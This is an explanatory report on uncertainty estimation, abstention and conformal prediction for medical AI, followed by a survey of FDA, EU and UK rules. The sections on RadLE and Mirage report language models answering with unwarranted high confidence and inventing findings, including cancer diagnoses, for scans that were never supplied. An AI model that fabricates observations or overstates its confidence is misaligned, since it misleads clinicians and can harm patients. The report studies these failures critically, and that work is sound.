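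## Uncertainty estimates and abstention

OOD detectors compare an input with the development data. Uncertainty estimates instead measure how much several predictions for the same input differ, assuming that they will differ more when the development data provided too little evidence about such inputs. A system can use either score to decide when to abstain, which means withholding its prediction and passing the case to a person.

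### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Developers build a deep ensemble by training the same network several times, usually on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights, so the finished networks differ slightly. For a new patient, software averages the networks' predicted probabilities and uses their spread to measure uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a range of predictions from one network, so no extra networks have to be trained. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are on when the model is in use. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random and runs each input several times, so the predictions can vary. This takes several times as long as running the network once.

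A wide spread suggests epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge. A narrow spread is much harder to interpret. Suppose the developers of the invented sepsis model fit five versions, all with a constant of −3 and with slopes of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90:

| Lactate passed to the models | Five log-odds | Five probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.6 to −1.2 | 17% to 23% |
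| 6 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 77% to 92% |
| 18 (unit error) | 9.6 to 13.2 | All above 99.99% |

The log-odds vary most for the unit error, but the logistic function turns all five values into probabilities of practically 100%. An ensemble that measures uncertainty by the spread of probabilities would therefore rate this prediction as its most certain. Measuring the spread of the log-odds instead would catch the error.

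Neither measure would help with the patient who has just had a seizure and has a lactate of 6. The five models return 77% to 92%, as they would for a patient with sepsis, because they all learned from the same records and use the same single input. Ensembles of neural networks can fail in the same way. If the training task doesn't reward features that distinguish a tumour from pneumonia, every network may discard them.

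### Tests of error detection

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested whether such methods could identify a model's wrong predictions. It compared nine confidence scores, including those from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on six medical image datasets, such as chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None consistently did better than the simplest, the softmax probability of the predicted class.

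The scores still separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC above 0.75 on every collection. But on most collections, a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct predictions missed a large share of the errors.

Ensembles made more accurate predictions than single networks but were not consistently better at identifying their own errors. On the retinal photographs, the AUC for diagnosis rose from 0.899 for a single network to 0.918 for an ensemble of three.

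Bernhardt and colleagues also showed that better calibration does not necessarily help separate right from wrong predictions. They simulated two models that made the same predictions, one calibrated and one whose confidence never fell below 90%. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45 respectively, but both separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.82 because they ranked the cases in the same order. A hospital would only have to set a different confidence threshold for each.

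The benchmark mainly used familiar inputs, and the images in three of its collections were only 28 by 28 pixels. Later tests included clearly unfamiliar inputs. On Anthony and Kamnitsas's images with rulers and annotations, described earlier, softmax confidence was only moderately good at detecting wrong diagnoses.

*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a different task. The model converts an ordinary CT scan of the aorta into an image that looks as if the patient had received a contrast agent. The researchers trained it on patients from Oxford and tested six uncertainty methods on 61 scans from five countries. Eighteen of the scans contained stents, metal tubes that never appeared in the training data. Uncertainty helped identify both wrong anatomy and stents, and Monte Carlo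 dropout was among the best methods. It flagged severe failures reliably but was poor at ranking good images.

This doesn't contradict the earlier benchmark, because a generated image has thousands of pixels at which repeated runs can differ, while a diagnostic model may return only one number. The reference outlines for the external scans also came from networks trained on the Oxford data, although the researchers checked each outline by hand.

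### Selective prediction and its workload

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

selective error = wrong predictions among accepted cases / accepted cases

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is any good, also lowers the selective error. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. Suppose a chest X-ray model is wrong for 80 of 1,000 images a week, and a radiologist needs four minutes to read each image that the model passes on:

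| Confidence needed | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective error | Images referred | Radiologist's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 0 hours |
| 70% | 90% | 45 | 5.0% | 100 | 7 hours |
| 85% | 75% | 20 | 2.7% | 250 | 17 hours |
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 33 hours |

The first 100 referrals remove 35 errors, or about one for every three images the radiologist reads. Moving from 85% to 95% removes only 15 more errors and requires 250 more readings, about 17 per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and what else the radiologist could do with that time. The calculation assumes that the radiologist makes no mistakes.

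A lower curve does not always mean a better confidence score. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a more accurate model tends to have a lower curve even if its confidence score is no better at identifying errors.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports results for an AI that diagnoses cancer in prostate biopsies. The AI made 14 errors in 794 predictions on biopsies from the laboratory and scanner that supplied its training data. With abstention, it made one error and flagged 175 predictions (22%) as unreliable. More than nine in ten of the flagged predictions would have been correct. At these rates, a laboratory that handles 10,000 such biopsies a year would have about 13 errors and 2,200 referrals, instead of about 176 errors and no referrals.

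### Abstention thresholds after a shift

A threshold that gives a selective error of 2.7% on the development data may give a very different one on other data. Suppose the hospital in the chest X-ray example buys a new scanner, and the model now accepts 700 images a week at the 85% threshold, 95 of them with wrong predictions. The selective error has risen from 2.7% to 13.6%, but the share of images referred has risen only from 25% to 30%. Someone who watched only the referral rate might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had adjusted to the new scanner.

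The threshold fails because it depends on a relation between confidence and accuracy that the shift has changed. A hospital can check this by having a radiologist read a random sample of the accepted images. In a sample of 50, we would expect one or two errors before the shift and about seven after it.

The prostate study shows how a different mix of cases affects both the workload and the errors. On about 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, the AI flagged 143 predictions (80%), and its errors fell from 44 to three. The study reports a 2% error rate, which is correct across all the biopsies. But the AI accepted only about 36 predictions, so its selective error was about 8%, compared with 0.2% on ordinary biopsies. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. Abstention clearly prevented most of the errors, but the accepted predictions were much less reliable than usual.

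### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and chooses the sets so that they contain the true answer with a stated probability. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction, for a model that predicts death in intensive care. The steps are the same for sepsis:

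1. Set aside n patients with known outcomes whose records the developers did not use for training. These are the calibration patients.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true outcome. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose the permitted miss rate α, such as 10%. Sort the scores and let q be the r-th smallest, where r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
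4. For a new patient, calculate this score for every possible outcome, and include each outcome whose score is at most q.

With 19 calibration patients and α = 10%, r is 18, so q is the second-highest score. If q is 0.70, the set includes each outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives sepsis a probability of 86%, the set contains only "sepsis", and at 20% it contains only "no sepsis". At 51% it contains both, so the hospital could pass that patient to a doctor. With a smaller q, a set can also be empty.

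The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

Researchers call this probability coverage, a term they also use for an unrelated quantity, the share of cases that a selective model accepts. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 19 others, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, probability of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true outcome.

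This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a bad model will often produce sets that contain every outcome. It does require the patients, including the new one, to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. Independent patients from one unchanging population meet this condition.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. If a tenth of patients are rare cases, and the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of common patients but only 45% of rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found this pattern in small photographs, a tenth of which came from a corrupted collection. Standard conformal sets reached the 90% target overall but fell short on the images where the model was least reliable. The paper proposes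 a variant that did better on those images without making the sets larger.

### Loss of the guarantee and weighted conformal prediction

After a shift, the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If the sepsis model received every lactate in mg/dL, almost all patients would get a very high probability of sepsis, and almost every set would contain only "sepsis". About 20% of the patients have sepsis, so coverage would fall from 90% to little more than 20%. The sets would also look more decisive, because hardly any would contain both outcomes.

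*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that a change in prevalence alone can also break the guarantee. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones. If 20% of patients are sick, coverage is 90%. If 60% are sick, it falls to 80%, even though the model recognises each group as well as before. The paper confirmed this by resampling its test images to change the mix of diagnoses.

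Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives each calibration patient a weight based on the likelihood ratio

w(x) = how common input x is at the new hospital / how common it was in the calibration data

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are young and 20 are old, while the new hospital treats equal numbers of each. Each young patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 5% of the young and 30% of the old have scores above 0.6, then 10% of the calibration patients do, so 0.6 is roughly the unweighted threshold. At the new hospital, 17.5% of patients would have scores above it, and coverage would be 82.5%. The weighted method raises the threshold until the weights above it add up to 10% of the total.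 (The exact method also gives the new patient a weight.)

To apply the correction, the hospital must know the likelihood ratio or estimate it, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes is possible. Estimating it requires inputs from the new hospital but no outcomes. The same inputs must also correspond to the same risk at both hospitals, so the method cannot correct for a new treatment that changes outcomes. Finally, the calibration data must include every kind of patient seen at the new hospital. If they include no one with a recent seizure, for example, the hospital has no scores from such patients to weight more heavily.

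Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because a few patients count for more. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 100 calibration patients have an effective sample size of about 64. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in which some inputs have a ratio of about 21. Certain guarantees that depend on the largest ratio are then only as strong as they would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

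For a prevalence shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to build the weights in the same way from outcome frequencies. This requires that the hospital know how common the condition is among its own patients and that the condition look the same as before.

### Coverage before and after a shift

The preprint *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, whose recalibrated kidney disease models failed on outside data, also tested conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. The models were trained on patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease, compared with 23.7% of patients in the outside data from Boston.

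| Model | Coverage, Indian test patients | Coverage, Boston patients | Boston patients given a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 23% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% |

Three of the five models gave nearly every Boston patient a single answer, and most of those answers were wrong. The logistic regression's coverage equals the share of patients who had the disease, as it would if the model had labelled everyone as having it. The boosted trees returned an empty set for about half of the patients, so a hospital could have passed those cases to a doctor, but only about half of the model's remaining answers were correct.

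This was an extreme test. Only 97 Boston patients took part, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing for all of them, so the software filled in typical values from India. The Indian data were also so easy that every model had an AUC of 1.00 on them.

A study by You and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary differences between hospitals. They used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 American hospitals and never tested on a hospital they had used for calibration. They split the patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, and reported how far coverage was from 90% in the worse of the two groups. With one threshold for everyone, the average gap was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. Between care units of a single hospital, it was 6 to 8 points.

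Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in all six comparisons, with a median gain of 1.9 points. But when the researchers assessed each test hospital in the 82-hospital cohort separately, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. When a study combines hospitals, coverage that is too high at one can cancel out coverage that is too low at another. A hospital should therefore measure coverage on its own patients instead of relying on an average from elsewhere.

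*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a model of pancreatic cancer subtypes to a second group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% with and without weighting, below the 95% target. The paper attributes the shortfall to differences between the two groups that the weighting did not remove.

The simplest fix is to collect new calibration data from patients at the hospital where the model will be used, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends. At a coverage target of 90%, this takes at least nine patients with known outcomes, and more for a stable threshold. With fewer than nine, the formula gives no finite threshold, so every prediction set contains every possible outcome.

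A small sample can also reveal a shift when a model fails badly. In the prostate study, conformal prediction detected systematic differences with 49 samples from a new scanner and with only 10 from a new laboratory and scanner. If prediction sets are expected to miss the correct label 10% of the time, five or more misses among 10 independent biopsies would occur by chance in only about one in 600 tests.

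### Confidence in fluent text

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT can state their confidence in words or numbers, but these statements are generated text like the rest of the answer. When a model writes "I am 90% confident", nothing ensures that nine in ten such answers are right. Stated confidence has to be compared with the model's accuracy on similar cases before it can be treated as a calibrated probability.

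*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) shows how to make this comparison, using open language models and the Spanish medical residency examination. Under the exam's scoring, a question is worth answering if the chance of being right is at least 25%. A model's probabilities for the four options add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least 25%, and a model that relied on these probabilities would never leave a question blank. The researchers instead sorted a model's answers from its seven other examinations into ten groups by confidence. They then used each group's accuracy as the probability that a new answer in that confidence range was right.

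A hospital could recalibrate a model's confidence scores using its own scans. If the model had been right in 60% of the cases it scored at 90% confidence, the hospital would treat the next 90% score as 60%. Like any calibration, this correction could become wrong if the data later shifted.

The probability then determines when to abstain, by the same reasoning as the treatment threshold. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 90%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which attributes this kind of rule to Chow, warns that if a model's confidence is uncalibrated, its cutoff for abstaining does not match the intended probability, however often it abstains.

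### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) to test whether general-purpose and medical models can identify diagnoses they should leave to a radiologist. The lab's earlier paper, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro was 51% accurate on the first version, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

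The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new version of the test and reports that a full scientific paper will follow. The lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

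The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists, but it scored fewer points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index that combines the reliability of a model's own answers, the share of cases it answers and how well it hands over uncertain ones. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

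According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 90 right gains 900 points but loses 1,100 on the 110 it gets wrong, for a score of −200. If it had instead abstained on 60 of those cases, only 12 of which it had got right, it would have scored 780 − 620 = 160.

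The main score tests the confidence scale less directly. If gains and losses match at every level, as the description suggests, the best strategy is to claim the highest confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, even if the model is only 55% sure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends also grading the stated confidence with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best expected score only when it states its true probability.

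### Descriptions of missing images

General-purpose models can also describe a scan they were never given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected questions about images in 20 categories, several of them medical, and removed the images. They counted how often a model described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the instructions that researchers often add when testing such models, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

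The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide or skin photograph, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and answers without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could be diagnosed with cancer.

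*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models do this because their training data never contain absent or mismatched images. A model can often answer correctly from the wording of a question alone, so training does little to make it depend on the image. The paper also suggests that the invented findings are often signs of disease because people are more likely to publish images that show something noteworthy. These explanations are hypotheses, but Asadi and colleagues found strong evidence that the wording can be enough to answer correctly. They trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it any images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading image models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

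Software can easily check that an image is attached to a question, but it is harder to tell whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone cannot show this, and compares each answer with the model's answer when the image is removed. A hospital could run the same comparison on past cases. If the answers hardly change, the model is probably not relying on the scans, and its stated confidence does not indicate whether a particular scan is suitable.

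The hospital would have to repeat the comparison for each use. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested ten subject areas and found that providing the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points in one area but only about one point in another.

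## What regulators require of makers and hospitals

Regulators authorise a clinical AI product for an intended use, such as helping radiologists find cancer on screening mammograms. An unfamiliar input can easily fall within that use. After the mammography machines in Scotland had their software upgraded, they were still taking screening mammograms, but Mia's recall rate roughly tripled. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules relevant to such cases, but the most detailed are either recommendations or not yet in force.

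### Binding rules in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices authorised up to 2023, 668 of them through this pathway. Makers of a new type of device can use the De Novo pathway instead. The FDA may then set special controls, which are binding conditions for every device of that type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes the controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. These controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

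Other binding rules cover medical devices in general, not just those that use AI. Makers must give adequate directions for safe use, validate their designs, investigate complaints and correct the causes of faults. They must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Because these rules are general, they do not specify how much a maker must find out about unfamiliar inputs.

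### The FDA's draft guidance on AI software

The FDA gives more specific advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued that January. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not bind makers, who may meet the legal requirements in another way.

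The FDA recommends that makers list the machines that can supply a model's inputs, or the specifications those machines must meet. Like the device metadata checks described earlier, the list would need to cover software versions. The FDA also wants instructions that help hospitals check whether their data are compatible. In its example, a hospital and a maker both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report.

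The FDA also advises makers to break down accuracy by patient group, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. But it does not expect each group to be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the maker makes a specific claim about that group. A maker could follow this advice and still have too few cancers from one scanner to notice a problem like the one on Philips machines in Switzerland.

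The FDA acknowledges that testing a device before sale may not fully control its risks, because hospitals change after they install it. The agency says makers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance, but it generally does not require one in a 510(k) submission unless a special control for that type of device requires it.

The FDA's advice on pulse oximeters is also unfinished. A January 2025 draft recommends how makers should collect clinical data and design studies to improve accuracy on darker skin (OR Manager, 2025). Taylor reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority. An AI maker whose model uses oximeter readings therefore cannot assume that the oximeter has passed the newer tests.

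### Updates, generative AI and the ECRI contract

A maker that finds a problem may need to change its model quickly. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on plans that allow this, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The maker describes future changes in a plan and asks the FDA to authorise them together with the device. It can then make the authorised changes without a new submission. A plan might set out how the maker will choose and test a new threshold when a scanner's software changes. This would speed up the repair, but someone would still have to notice the problem first.

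The FDA has requested public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, with a deadline of 1 December 2025 (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The request does not impose any duties on makers or hospitals.

National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) is not even draft guidance. The discussion paper addresses the problem that nobody can test every question a user might ask a chatbot. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is considering a system that would rate risk by how independently a device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Makers would test a device's competence somewhat as medical schools test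 doctors, first on benchmarks and then under realistic clinical conditions. The tests might cover whether a device stays within its stated purpose and explains its uncertainty (National Law Review).

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sample answers. That exchange would protect patients only if the monitoring happens and covers changes to a general-purpose model that the device maker licenses from another company. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

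In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from American hospitals, publish the results in an online monitoring tool and test some devices itself. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only then, the data will not be complete before spring 2028. The announcement includes no new requirement for hospitals to take part or for makers to monitor their products.

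### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on both makers and hospitals. Under Article 6, an AI medical device is "high-risk" if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Act applies in addition to medical device law, and makers can use one assessment and one set of documents for both.

| | FDA draft guidance (recommendations) | EU AI Act (high-risk duties) |
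|---|---|---|
| Input specifications | List compatible devices and ways of acquiring the data | Specify the input data in the instructions, where appropriate (Article 13) |
| Limits | State all known limitations, such as few training patients with a rare form of a disease | State foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy (Article 13) |
| Robustness | Test foreseeable changes in the inputs, depending on the risk | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies (Article 15) |
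| Human oversight | Test the user and the device together where appropriate | Enable people to spot unexpected performance, override the output and stop the system (Article 14) |
| Monitoring after sale | Have a monitoring plan, although a 510(k) submission generally need not include it | Makers collect performance data (Article 72), and hospitals monitor use and report risks (Article 26) |

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and to December 2027 for other high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. In December 2025 the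 European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies. If a device works in combination with other equipment, the maker must ensure that the combination is safe and state any known restrictions. The maker must also collect data on its products after sale and report serious incidents. Article 88 also requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.

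### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, AI medical devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, not the EU's AI Act. Amendments in force since June 2025 require makers to run a surveillance system after sale, look for trends and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The amendments cover devices in general and set no separate test for unfamiliar inputs. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to give non-binding advice on new rules for AI in healthcare.

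In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only with proper enforcement and funding.

### Who would have to notice a scanner upgrade?

Suppose the Scottish upgrade happened at an American hospital that used the AI in its daily work. The maker of the mammography machine would have to validate the software change. It would test whether the machine still produces images that radiologists can read, but the general rules do not clearly require it to test the change with another company's AI.

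The AI maker may not know about the upgrade unless its software reads the version number or the hospital tells it. Once the maker receives a complaint, it must investigate. It must report a malfunction to the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It is hard to argue that unnecessary patient recalls meet this standard and easier to argue that missed cancers do, but missed cancers take much longer to discover.

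The hospital must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. American mammography rules also require clinics to audit their results every year, but the next audit could be many months after the upgrade. Radiologists would probably complain within days about the extra recalls, and the FDA's rules would then require the AI maker to respond. However, no general rule clearly requires anyone to check the recall rate in the week after an upgrade.

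From August 2028, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will give the hospital a clearer duty to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and to tell the maker and stop using the system if it has reason to think it poses a risk. What the hospital has to monitor will depend largely on whether those instructions mention software upgrades and recall rates. The exemption for older products could also leave out an AI that the hospital bought before that date. For now, the rules on trends in the EU and Great Britain put the duty on the AI maker, which needs the hospital's data to see a trend.

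Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports advice from ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, that buyers should decide in advance how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline. He also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray still has to audit how often clinicians catch the AI's serious errors.

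### Evidence behind authorised devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed all AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three to a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup.

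The true figures are probably somewhat higher. The reviewers found registered trials through links in the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, so they could easily miss a trial that began after clearance. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA receives reports that the public cannot see. One of their examples of failure, the Epic Sepsis Model, reached hospitals without FDA authorisation, so its failure does not show that the FDA's standard for clearance is too low.

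The missing descriptions of the test data may matter more to a hospital worried about unfamiliar patients. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, only 127 had public summaries that gave the study's locations, and only 31 had summaries that described the patients' demographics. Without that information, a hospital cannot tell how closely its patients resemble those in the maker's study.

### Stricter duties and their cost

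Abulibdeh and colleagues argue for stricter evidence requirements because a device can gain 510(k) clearance by resembling an earlier one that had no good clinical study. Makers also have little financial reason to run a trial if insurers will pay for a cleared device without one.

The concern about burden has had more influence on recent American policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) quotes Makary, then FDA commissioner, on the need to "cut unnecessary regulation". He also planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, while stressing monitoring after sale. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images still counts, but the agency removed a discussion of automation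 bias and urgent decisions, which widens the range of software that clinicians can use without FDA review (Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026)). A senator, however, has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*).

Some stricter duties would be very expensive. The mammography machines in the British audit had between 14 and 49 combinations of model and software version. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% requires about 85 cancers per combination, so testing them all would take about 1,200 to 4,200 cancers, or 150,000 to 520,000 screens. Small companies could not afford this, and new versions would appear before they had finished. A large trial of patient outcomes would not cover those later versions either.

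Other duties would cost little. A maker could list the software versions it has tested, and a hospital could tell the maker about each upgrade and count recalls for a few weeks afterwards. Recall counts do not reveal missed cancers, so regulators would still have to decide who pays to follow up the women the AI did not recall.
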